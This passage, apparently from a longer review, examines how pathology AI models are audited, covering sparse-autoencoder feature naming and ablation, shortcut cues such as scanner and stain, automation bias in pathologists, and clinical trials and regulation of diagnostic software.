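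Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues examined a model that predicts HPV infection from head and neck tumours with an AUROC of 0.90. In one group of HPV-positive slides, they found that many of the cells in the regions most relevant to the prediction were inflammatory cells outside the tumour. All the slides in that group came from the tonsil, a common site for HPV-related tumours, so the model may have learned to recognise the site. Testing it on tonsil tumours with and without HPV would show how much of its accuracy depends on recognising the site.

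A heatmap that marks the tumour can't establish that the model recognises cancer, because the model could be responding to the tumour's stain or to another trait that such tumours share. Recolouring the slides can test whether it relies on the stain, and stratifying the test cases by the other trait can test whether it relies on that trait.

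## Naming internal features and removing them

Recolouring slides or stratifying test cases can check only for cues that someone has thought of. Researchers with access to a network's internals can also break its embeddings down into separate visual features, ask pathologists what each one shows, and switch chosen features off to see whether the diagnosis changes.

The individual numbers in an embedding are a poor basis for naming and removing features because each usually responds to several unrelated things. If one number rises with both fused glands and dark stain, removing it removes information about both. Researchers therefore first use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the embedding as a set of features, hoping each will correspond to one thing.

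### How a sparse autoencoder works

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. As *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains, a sparse autoencoder uses a longer list of numbers instead, but keeps most of them at or near zero. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use a simple version. For an embedding $z$, it computes

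$$h = \max\big(0,\; W_e(z - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d h + b_d.$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. It turns the embedding into a list $h$ of activations, one per feature, and replaces any negative value with zero. The right-hand formula is the decoder, which rebuilds the embedding. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_d$, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the activations. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

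$$\|\hat{z} - z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activation, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

Take an embedding of just two numbers, (3.2, 4), and a dictionary of three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). With $\lambda$ = 0.5, three ways of describing the embedding compare as follows:

| Active features | Rebuilt embedding | Reconstruction error | Sum of activations | Total |
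|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × A and 4 × B | (3.2, 4) | 0 | 7.2 | 3.60 |
| 0.2 × A and 5 × C | (3.2, 4) | 0 | 5.2 | 2.60 |
| 5 × C | (3, 4) | 0.04 | 5 | 2.54 |

The last description has the lowest total, although it rebuilds the embedding slightly less well. If tiles with a high value of C all contain fused glands, a pathologist can name C. But nothing in the formula refers to tissue, so training doesn't guarantee that anyone can name a feature. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations.

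To remove C, a tester sets its activation to zero. If the diagnostic model then receives the rebuilt embedding, it also loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, such as the leftover 0.2, so the tester should first check that the model gives the same answers on rebuilt embeddings with nothing removed. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, ran this check on several diagnostic models and found that predictions hardly changed.

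### Methods that start from a list of concepts

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, by Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, contrasts sparse autoencoders with two older methods.

To find a *concept activation vector*, researchers collect tiles that show a concept, such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands, and tiles that don't. They fit a linear classifier to separate the two groups' embeddings, and the vector $v$ is the direction in which that classifier's score rises fastest. If the diagnostic model's cancer score is $S(z)$, its sensitivity to the concept is

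$$\nabla S(z) \cdot v.$$

If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the vector for "cribriform" is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so moving the embedding slightly towards "cribriform" would raise the score. The method doesn't change the diagnostic model.

A *concept bottleneck model* is built around a list of concepts. It estimates how strongly each one is present, then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. This makes the last step easy to follow, but the diagnosis can't use evidence that the listed concepts don't capture. The estimate for a concept such as cribriform glands could also depend partly on stain.

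Both methods require someone to choose the concepts beforehand, and few people would think to include a particular laboratory's batch of eosin. A sparse autoencoder learns features before anyone names them, so an audit could in principle reveal a cue that nobody expected.

### The steps of an audit

A full audit of a diagnostic model would go like this:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings from the encoder that the model uses.
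2. Rank the features by their influence on the diagnosis.
3. Show at least two pathologists tiles on which a feature is strongly active, weakly active and inactive. They name it independently, without seeing the model's predictions.
4. Give the names to other pathologists and ask them to predict where each feature is active on new tiles. If they can't, the name is wrong or too vague.
5. Set the named features to zero and rerun the model.
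6. Repeat the removal with many random sets of other features, matched for number and activity.

The random sets are necessary because removing almost anything disturbs a network a little.

Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Histoscope*, tested the naming step on bowel tissue. Their autoencoder rewrites UNI embeddings using a dictionary of 49,152 features, 250 of them active in each tile, according to the model's download page, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*. Two pathologists rated panels of tiles blind and judged that 82% showed a single concept. They saw a single concept in all 50 features that the software had labelled as single-concept and in 32 of the 38 it had labelled as mixed, mostly because the feature showed one kind of structure that occurs in several diagnoses. Those two groups come to 82 of 88, or 93%, so the overall 82% must include other panels that did worse.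 The ratings don't test whether a diagnostic model uses the features.

A feature's name is easier to check if it refers to something countable. In *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, researchers from the company PathAI found features in a pathology encoder that correlated strongly with the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes in a tile. They found none in an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs. They also followed features through the pathology encoder's layers and found that the encoder became robust to scanner type in its later layers. Some features mixed several concepts.

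Some researchers use a language model to name features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) had one describe 100 features from each of two encoders for CT and MRI scans. A separate run of the same model then tried to pick the right description for each feature out of five. It succeeded for 83 features from one encoder and 70 from the other, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. Both runs could make the same mistake, however, and no clinician checked the descriptions.

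Wesp and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a network with random weights. Some of the autoencoders reconstructed the network's embeddings well, explaining up to 91.5% of the variation. But classifiers using their features reached an AUROC of at most 0.65 for recognising anatomy, compared with 0.91 for the trained network's full embeddings. Low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful.

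### Removing 69 named features from a prostate grader

Zafeiriou and colleagues carried out the removal step in detail. They divided prostate tissue into squares about 32 micrometres across and used the encoder UNI2-h to describe each square with 1,536 numbers. Their autoencoder, which they first trained on 4,048 biopsies from PANDA's Dutch hospital, converts these numbers into 2,048 features, about 48 of which are active in each square. A grading network takes all the features as input and predicts where each Gleason pattern occurs.

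The researchers named the features using 812 small tissue cores on which three pathologists had each outlined structures such as cribriform glands. They trained the autoencoder further so that a small set of features would predict what share of the pathologists had marked each square. This gave names to 69 features, covering six structures. Because the names were part of the training target, they are more likely to fit the features, but the method has little chance of discovering an unexpected cue.

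The researchers then set the named features for each Gleason pattern to zero and counted how many squares the network still assigned to that pattern. They repeated this with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matched to the named set in size and in how often its features were active.

| Pattern | Structures named | Features removed | Change, all 506 test slides | Change, 100 slides | Random sets, same 100 slides |
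|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Well-formed glands | 16 | −98% | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | Cribriform glands; poorly formed or fused glands | 34 | −49% | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | Cords, solid groups, dead tissue inside the tumour | 20 | −90% | −88% | −15% to +31% |

A named set no different from the random ones would still have a 1 in 21 chance of producing the largest drop. The size of the gap is much stronger evidence than the ranking.

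Matching the random and named sets on total activation within the tumour would make the comparison fairer. The named features are 3.4% of the dictionary but account for roughly 40% of all activation in tumour tissue. Removing random features that are active just as often, but weakly or mostly outside the tumour, would take much less away from the grading network. However, removing the features for well-formed glands raised pattern 4 predictions by 52% and pattern 5 predictions by 19%. The network was still finding cancer, but apparently assigned a higher pattern to tissue that no longer seemed to have well-formed glands.

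### The surviving half of pattern 4

With all 34 named features removed, the network still made about half of its pattern 4 predictions, which it must have based on unnamed features. Zafeiriou and colleagues think the list of names is too short. Pattern 4 covers the widest range of structures, and one of them, the glomeruloid gland, has no named features because the pathologists had outlined too few examples.

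That is plausible, but the unnamed features could also include traces of staining or scanning. All the network's training slides came from one hospital, so training did not require it to ignore that hospital's colours. The removal experiment can't distinguish these explanations. A tester could take the squares where the prediction survived, find the unnamed features that contribute most to it, and have pathologists name those features blind. If they recognise glomeruloid glands, the list was too short. If they see only a shade of purple in common, the next step would be to recolour or rescan the slides.

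A large drop in predictions after removing features shows that the network depends on them, but each feature may respond to more than its name suggests. On 203 cores not used to name the features, all 16 features for well-formed glands matched that structure better than any other. Only one of the five features for dead tissue inside the tumour matched its own name best, because pathologists often mark this structure where they also mark cords, and the feature sets for the two structures share most of their features. Removing the five reduced pattern 5 predictions by 65%, but this is weak evidence of how much the network relies on dead tissue.

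Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the naming process in seven runs, three of them with separately pretrained autoencoders. For five of the six structures, the features' accuracy in locating them changed by less than 0.01 AUROC across runs. For dead tissue, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. The overall consistency is reassuring because autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different features. But every run fitted its features to the same kind of outlines, so the result shows that an autoencoder can reliably find the structures again, but not that the same features recur.

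The system lost little accuracy by using the sparse features. The researchers trained one network on the features and an otherwise identical one on UNI2-h's output. On slides from the training hospital, the feature-based network had a weighted kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the other, but outlined the patterns slightly less precisely. On slides from another hospital, it outlined patterns 4 and 5 better. The network that combines the features into a grade is as opaque as any other network, so the system is only partly interpretable in Rudin's sense.

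### The same biopsies on three scanners

The system's grades agreed less closely with pathologists' grades when the scanner changed. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested it on the 339 Iraqi biopsies that Muhammad Ali and colleagues had scanned on three machines. On Leica scans, its weighted kappa with three pathologists ranged from 0.75 to 0.80, close to the pathologists' agreement with each other (0.75 to 0.84). On Hamamatsu scans, it fell to between 0.63 and 0.73.

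Having named features evidently didn't keep the system's grades consistent when the scanner changed. Its grades for Leica and Hamamatsu scans of the same biopsies agreed at only 0.74. The three ordinary models in Muhammad Ali and colleagues' study stayed above 0.90, perhaps because their training slides came from several laboratories and scanners.

The named features hinted at the problem, accounting for 38% of activation in tumour tissue on Leica scans but 31% on Hamamatsu scans. A developer could monitor that share without any diagnoses. The network without sparse features also did worse on Hamamatsu scans, and did so in more of the comparisons than the network with them. Zafeiriou and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem arises before the autoencoder, which would place it in the scans or in UNI2-h.

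### Auditing a detector that already exists

Zafeiriou and colleagues designed their grader around its features. A hospital is more likely to want an audit of a model built without a sparse autoencoder. Kim and colleagues developed PICASSO to audit such models. They trained it on Virchow2 embeddings of more than 120 million tiles from 32 types of cancer. Its dictionary has 40,960 features, 30 of which are active in each tile.

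They used it on a model that finds breast cancer metastases in the CAMELYON16 slides, ranking the features by integrated gradients, the method used on pixels to make heatmaps. Among 1,000 images the model had called tumour, removing the five most important features changed the answer to normal in more than 80%. The ranking therefore identifies features the model depends on. Removing them doesn't test whether their names are accurate, and a large effect is unsurprising because the five were chosen for their importance.

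Two pathologists, both unblinded collaborators on the study, named PICASSO's features by looking at the tiles that activated each one most strongly. For subtler features, they also looked at generated images in which the feature became gradually stronger. The two most influential features in the metastasis model showed signs a pathologist would look for. The first showed sheets and cords of large tumour cells with enlarged nuclei, and the second showed a mixture of lymphocytes and tumour cells with darker nuclei.

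Kim and colleagues also checked the names against gene activity measured at thousands of spots on tissue from four patients. The strength of the tumour-cell feature had a correlation of 0.49 with the activity of a gene typical of epithelial cells. Breast cancer cells are epithelial and most cells in a normal lymph node are not, so this supports the name, though only four patients were tested.

The two features that most influenced predictions of EGFR mutations in lung cancer showed "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland. Kim and colleagues describe this as a previously unrecognised sign of the mutation. Across 530 patients, however, the features' correlations with the mutation were only 0.19 and 0.33. Shahamatdar and colleagues' networks had predicted mutations by recognising tumour subtypes, and hobnailing could likewise be part of a growth pattern in which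 the mutation is common. Testing hobnailing within a single growth pattern would help to settle this. Inspecting the features can't answer the question, but it is useful because it identifies a trait for the stratified test that might otherwise have been left out.

### Switching off an artefact

If a feature records an artefact, a developer can try to repair the model by switching that feature off. Kim and colleagues tested this with tissue folds, which occur when a section creases on the glass. They deliberately trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds were associated with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which folds were associated with tumour. Its sensitivity was 99.0% on held-out data with the original association and 61.2% on the reversed data. Zeroing five features related to folds raised sensitivity on the reversed data to 95.0% without retraining.

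That recovers most of the loss, but a buyer would also want to know the specificity. The classifier had learned to treat folds as evidence of normal tissue, so removing the five fold features should push its answers towards tumour, which could cause more false alarms. The researchers also knew to look for folds, and they found the features by training another classifier on 2,000 tiles that people had labelled as folded or clean.

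Witte and colleagues tried to remove the scanner's influence from a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years of surgery. Using images of the same tissue from two acquisition set-ups, they trained a classifier on the sparse features to tell the set-ups apart, then masked the features it relied on most. They trained the relapse model on the remaining features.

| Relapse model | AUROC, two known set-ups | AUROC, four new set-ups |
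|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 sparse features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 features masked | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features masked | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gains over the original embeddings were about one point at best. On the two known set-ups, most of the gain came from using sparse features, not from masking any of them. On one of the new set-ups, every version with sparse features did worse than the original embeddings.

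Masking 3,500 of 3,840 features gave the best results on new set-ups, possibly just because a model with only 340 inputs overfits less. Masking 3,500 random features and retraining would show whether the choice of features mattered. Witte and colleagues did compare masking random and chosen features on a version of the robustness index, which rose much more when the chosen ones were masked. They also found that many of the scanner-related features were active on the same tissue in both sets of images. These features may reflect real structures that one set-up shows more clearly, in which case masking them would also remove some biological information.

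They retrained the relapse model after masking those features, so their experiment shows how well a new model performs without them, not how much the original model relied on them. An audit of a finished product has to remove the features without changing the rest of the model, as Kim and colleagues did.

### Why the dictionary matters

The features an autoencoder finds depend on its dictionary size as well as its random seed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that in language models, features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, and that dictionaries are incomplete. "Cribriform glands" might therefore be one feature in one dictionary, several in another and missing from a third. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* points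 out that a larger dictionary also has more chances to match any given concept by luck.

The result of a removal can also depend on the dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two encoders for everyday photographs. Li removed a feature, then separately removed its closest match from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. A developer who reports that a model depends on a certain feature should therefore repeat the removal with a second dictionary.

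The usual quality checks also appear too easy to pass. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. Features that people can name and edit may therefore not be the ones the network uses. No feature passed Li's test when its match came from an autoencoder with random directions, so that test was harder to pass by accident. A pathology audit could include the same control.

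Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. This is a particular concern in pathology, where an auditor may most need to find an artefact that appears in one slide out of a thousand.

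### What a removal does to the network

In practice, the grading network would never receive a tumour tile with all its tumour features set to zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that a network's internal values depend closely on one another, so changing any of them on its own nearly always creates a combination that doesn't occur naturally. The prediction may then change because the network is in an unfamiliar state rather than because it has lost the evidence.

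*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is also an arbitrary replacement for many internal values. Researchers can instead use the average value or a value from another input. For any single sparse feature, zero is at least a normal value, because each feature is inactive in most tiles. For a group of features, a tester could copy the activations from a benign tile on the same slide and check whether the result is similar to the result with zeros.

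The random removals indicate roughly how much removing any set of features can change the predictions. In Zafeiriou and colleagues' study, removing unrelated features changed the number of pattern 5 predictions by between −15% and +31%. A 10% drop after removing a named set would therefore have been uninformative, but the actual drop was 88%, far outside that range.

The opposite error is to conclude that a model ignores a cue because removing one feature had no effect. If two features record the scanner's colour and either alone is enough to influence the grade, removing one changes nothing. The tester has to remove them together, which requires knowing that both exist.

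### Whether inspection has found what testing missed

None of these studies reports that inspection found a fault outcome testing had missed. Kim and colleagues found the expected signs of cancer when they audited the metastasis model, and they had planted the tissue-fold shortcut themselves. In Zafeiriou and colleagues' study, comparison with pathologists established the drop in performance on Hamamatsu scans. Witte and colleagues found scanner-related features using images whose source they already knew.

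In work on chest X-rays, researchers also knew about the shortcuts before they looked for them inside the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a classifier for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, whose positive training cases all had a chest drain. The researchers had a language model screen the classifier's sparse features for misleading cues, but they told it about the drains in its instructions. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had established such shortcuts from the behaviour of X-ray models, but the internal mechanism remained unknown.

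The pneumonia model's mistake about asthma, which its developers could read directly from a weight, is still the better example of a discovery by inspection. Planting shortcuts for a separate team to find would show whether sparse features allow the same kind of discovery in pathology. With PICASSO, that team would search about 10,000 features, each active in at least one tile in a thousand.

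## Trials with pathologists and monitoring in use

Testing a network on new slides or inspecting its features leaves out the pathologist who will use it. In most hospitals the pathologist makes the diagnosis, so patients benefit only if the software's advice leads to better decisions. A reliable model can still make care worse if pathologists follow its occasional mistakes, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*.

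### How pathologists respond to advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. The experts first worked unaided, then repeated the task two weeks later with the output of a real cell-detection network, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

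With the software, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum tumour content for one type of DNA sequencing. Experts switched to the software's side of this threshold in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. Of these switches, 38 introduced a mistake and only 29 corrected one.

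Those 38 cases give the study's automation bias rate of 7%, which could be too low or too high. It could be too low because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the software was right and couldn't mislead anyone. If the software was on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the images, for example, then the experts made a new error by following it in 27% of their estimates for those images. The rate could be too high because nobody repeated the task without the software, so some of the 38 cases may be ordinary inconsistency. An expert who estimates 24% one week might estimate 26% two weeks later.

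Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the experts moved towards the advice. If $I$ is the first estimate, $A$ the software's and $F$ the final one, reliance is

$$R = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}.$$

An expert who first says 20%, sees the software's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5, and has also crossed the 25% line. Average reliance was 0.51. It rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, which is the study's best evidence that time pressure matters. There were 19 automation bias errors in each condition. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. More experienced participants relied on the software less.

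Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists to distinguish two types of liver cancer on 80 slides, once with a network's help and once without. Average accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. But correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3, and wrong advice cut them to a quarter, at every level of experience.

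For a case that a pathologist would get right 90% of the time unaided, those figures mean 97% with correct advice and 69% with wrong advice. If every case were like this, the network would have to be right about 73% of the time to keep the pathologist's accuracy at 90%. The network was actually right 84% of the time, less often than the pathologists. A network can therefore help pathologists who are more accurate than it is, but if a new scanner lowers its accuracy far enough, it will make them less accurate.

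Both tools displayed explanations. The liver tool showed heatmaps, and the cell counter outlined the cells it had detected. Neither study included a group that worked without them, so we can't tell whether the explanations made wrong advice easier or harder to reject.

### From silent running to a randomised trial

Researchers can study software in clinical use in four main ways, usually in this order because the later designs expose patients to more risk.

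| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The software reads live cases, but nobody sees its output | Doesn't show how pathologists respond |
| Reader study | Pathologists read archived slides with and without the software | No patient depends on the answers, and the case mix is often unusual |
| Prospective comparison | Pathologists use the software on some live cases and not on others | The two groups of cases may differ in other ways |
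| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients' cases involve the software | Slow and expensive, and tests only one version |

Silent running also reveals technical failures. Browning and colleagues' study of Paige Prostate in English hospitals lost 14 of 1,660 cases because of problems with the software platform.

Most of the evidence for products on sale comes from reader studies. Silberman and colleagues report that in one study, Paige Prostate raised general pathologists' sensitivity from 88.7% to 96.6% without significantly reducing specificity.

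### Prospective trials in pathology

Researchers who test software on live cases need a reference standard that doesn't delay the patient's diagnosis. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, from the University Medical Center in Utrecht, explains that such a standard is easier to get for finding tumours than for grading them, because laboratories can use immunohistochemistry on every slide that looks negative. The Utrecht team designed two trials, both called CONFIDENT, around this stain.

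*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial, which covered 190 lymph-node specimens from patients with breast cancer. Pathologists used the software in alternate two-week periods, reading 100 specimens with it and 90 without it. In both groups, they ordered immunohistochemistry if they saw no metastasis on the H&E slides. The main outcome was how often they needed that stain to find a metastasis.

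They needed it for 10 of the 25 positive specimens in the software group (40%) and 15 of the 34 in the other group (44%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial's main result, a 32% reduction, appears only after adjusting for the size of the metastases. Some adjustment was reasonable, because the group without software happened to have 13 large metastases, which are easy to see, while the software group had four. But the result then depends on how well the adjustment worked. With so few positive specimens, even random allocation could have produced such an imbalance, so the trial needed to be larger as well as randomised.

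The other results also rest on small numbers. Pathologists found 8 of 10 micrometastases on H&E slides with the software and 7 of 14 without it (p = 0.21). They read the slides in 3 minutes 41 seconds with the software and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, but this comes from 27 timed readings by two people. In one specimen, the pathologist overlooked a micrometastasis that the software had outlined, a case that would have counted as a success in a test of the software alone.

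About two-thirds of the specimens contained no metastasis and still needed the stain, which limited the savings. To save much more, a hospital would have to skip the stain whenever the software finds nothing. The software alone missed 11 of the 59 positive specimens. Ten of those contained only isolated tumour cells, which often don't affect treatment, and the other had a micrometastasis in burnt tissue.

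Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, report the second trial, on prostate biopsies from 82 patients. Immunohistochemistry use per detected cancer fell by 45% with the software, which saved €1,700. Pathologists took a median of 139 seconds per slide with the software and 112 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. However, pathologists without the software read the H&E and immunohistochemistry slides together, while those with it read H&E first and ordered immunohistochemistry only when they needed it. A laboratory can switch to reading H&E first without buying software. A third group that read H&E first without assistance would have shown how much of the reduction came from the software.

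The effect of software on grading is harder to judge. In *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading*, another Utrecht study, uropathologists changed the grade group in 30 of 182 biopsy entries with tumour after seeing the software's output. Eleven of these changes were between grade groups 1 and 2, which can affect whether a man is treated or monitored. The study used the unassisted grade as its reference standard, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements.

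Browning and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them read with software. They compared an early period without the software, Paige Prostate, with a later one in which pathologists saw its output from the start. At one hospital, reports were ready 30 hours sooner on average, and all three hospitals ordered immunohistochemistry in significantly fewer cases. Changes in staff or working habits between the two periods could explain part of this. At the third hospital, only two of the four pathologists in the later period had taken part in the earlier one.

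All eight pathologists who answered the final survey were confident that, in most cases, tissue the software cleared was benign. In the later period, pathologists reported between 87% and 100% of cleared cases as benign, compared with roughly 80% when they recorded their own diagnosis first. The later figures are less reliable because pathologists saw the software's answer before making a diagnosis and may have missed the same cancers as the software.

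One case suggests that software can also affect pathologists before they see its output. A pathologist noticed a tiny spot and considered ordering immunohistochemistry, but recorded the spot as benign while expecting the software to flag it. The software flagged it, and the final diagnosis was cancer. The "unassisted" diagnoses in such a study may therefore be less careful than if pathologists did not expect the software's help, which would exaggerate its benefit.

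The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) quotes the lead author, Clare Verrill, as calling the results vital evidence for a safe roll-out. The results support using the AI as an aid to pathologists, but the study measured diagnoses, treatment decisions and workflow rather than patients' later health. Two of its authors also work for the vendor.

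Randomised trials are beginning. Nanfang Hospital in China has registered a trial, *AI-Assisted Pathologist Performance Improvement*, that aims to enrol 1,000 participants and complete its main measurements in June 2027. The hospital's second registered trial, *AI Models in Clinical Pathology Diagnosis*, is designed to measure accuracy, reading time, report quality and confidence, none of which is a patient outcome.

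### A randomised trial with 106,000 women

Breast screening offers stronger evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to one in which software assessed the mammogram first. The software sent lower-risk mammograms to one radiologist and higher-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* provides the counts.

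| | With software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. Because the whole interval is below that limit, the trial showed that the software pathway was *non-inferior*, but not that it reduced interval cancers. News reports, including The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, presented the 12% lower rate as a finding in its own right.

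The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it doesn't depend on preventing interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found. The software group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338 of 431). Some of the extra cancers may have been found at the next screening anyway, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Comparing the number of cancers in each group at the next screening round would help separate these explanations.

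The trial also found a specificity of 98.5% in both groups, and its interim results showed 44% less reading work for radiologists. Because the trial compared whole pathways, its results already include the effects of any automation bias among the radiologists. The results may not apply elsewhere, since the trial took place in one country's screening programme, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced readers.

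England began a larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If 350,000 women had their scans read with software and 350,000 without it, and the Swedish rates held, there would be about 543 interval cancers in the first group and 616 in the second. That difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant.

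### What each outcome can show

| Outcome | What an improvement shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | The same staff can read more cases | Less careful reading |
| Extra stains | Lower costs | Missed deposits, if negative slides no longer get the stain |
| Cancers found | People and software together find more | False alarms and harmless cancers |
| Interval cancers | Fewer missed cancers that soon cause trouble | Effects that take longer to appear |
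| Deaths, complications and quality of life | Patients are better off | Little, but results take years and the software may have changed by then |

A pathology department could track something similar to interval cancers by counting men diagnosed with prostate cancer within two years of a benign biopsy report. It would have to reread the original slides to check whether they showed cancer, because the needle may have missed the tumour.

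### What regulators and professional bodies require

In the US, software intended for diagnosis counts as a medical device and typically needs FDA review before sale. The authorisation can be narrow. Paige Prostate's, granted in 2021, covered only images from the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, because the company had not validated the software on any other machine.

Updates are a problem because retraining can change a network's answers. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a product. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without applying again. A product's behaviour can therefore change while its name and authorisation stay the same, so a hospital's contract should require notice of every new version.

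The FDA doesn't normally regulate how a laboratory uses a device. In 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the agency's attempt to regulate tests that laboratories develop for their own use. Separate federal rules still require these laboratories themselves to establish how well their tests perform.

In the European Union, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers AI that produces diagnostic results from patients' samples. Most software with a large effect on care falls into its higher-risk classes. For these, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews the evidence before the product is sold, and the manufacturer must monitor its performance afterwards.

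Silberman and colleagues' recommendations for the Digital Pathology Association are more specific about pathology. The working group advises laboratories and developers to validate an algorithm on every scanner model it will be used with, specify the smallest usable tissue sample, and compare visible findings with the judgement of at least three pathologists. One pathologist is enough when a laboratory is checking a product its developer has already validated. The group also recommends that a qualified pathologist oversee all clinical use. Its members included people from industry, and it didn't carry out a formal systematic review.

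A laboratory doesn't have to repeat the full validation for each scanner. It can scan the same slides on the validated machine and the new one, then compare the algorithm's results. Silberman and colleagues suggest, as an example, requiring a kappa above 0.8 or agreement of at least 95%, with stricter limits for riskier tasks. An algorithm can meet both limits and still have a serious fault. Suppose 500 of 1,000 slides show cancer, and the algorithm classifies every slide correctly on the old scanner but misses 50 cancers on the new one and makes no other errors. Agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.90, yet the algorithm now misses one cancer in ten. The laboratory should calculate agreement separately for cancerous and benign slides.

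Many hospitals skip this check altogether, according to Allerton (2026), in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*.

Reporting standards help readers find such gaps. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for randomised trials, researchers should report the software version, how they handled poor images, how people used the output and what errors occurred.

### What to record, and how a change shows up

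For every case, a hospital should log the software version, scanner, scanner settings, stain batch, the software's score and answer, the final diagnosis and any later correction. It should also log cases the software couldn't process. For a sample of cases, pathologists should record a diagnosis before they see the software's output. The hospital can then count how often the software's advice changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, as Rosbach and colleagues did.

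The share of cases the software flags gives the earliest warning, since nobody has to wait for final diagnoses. If it usually flags 40% of cases, chance will keep the figure between about 35% and 45% in most batches of 400. A jump to 50% after a scanner replacement would stand out, but the cause could be a new clinic sending patients rather than the scanner, so the hospital needs a second check in which the tissue stays the same.

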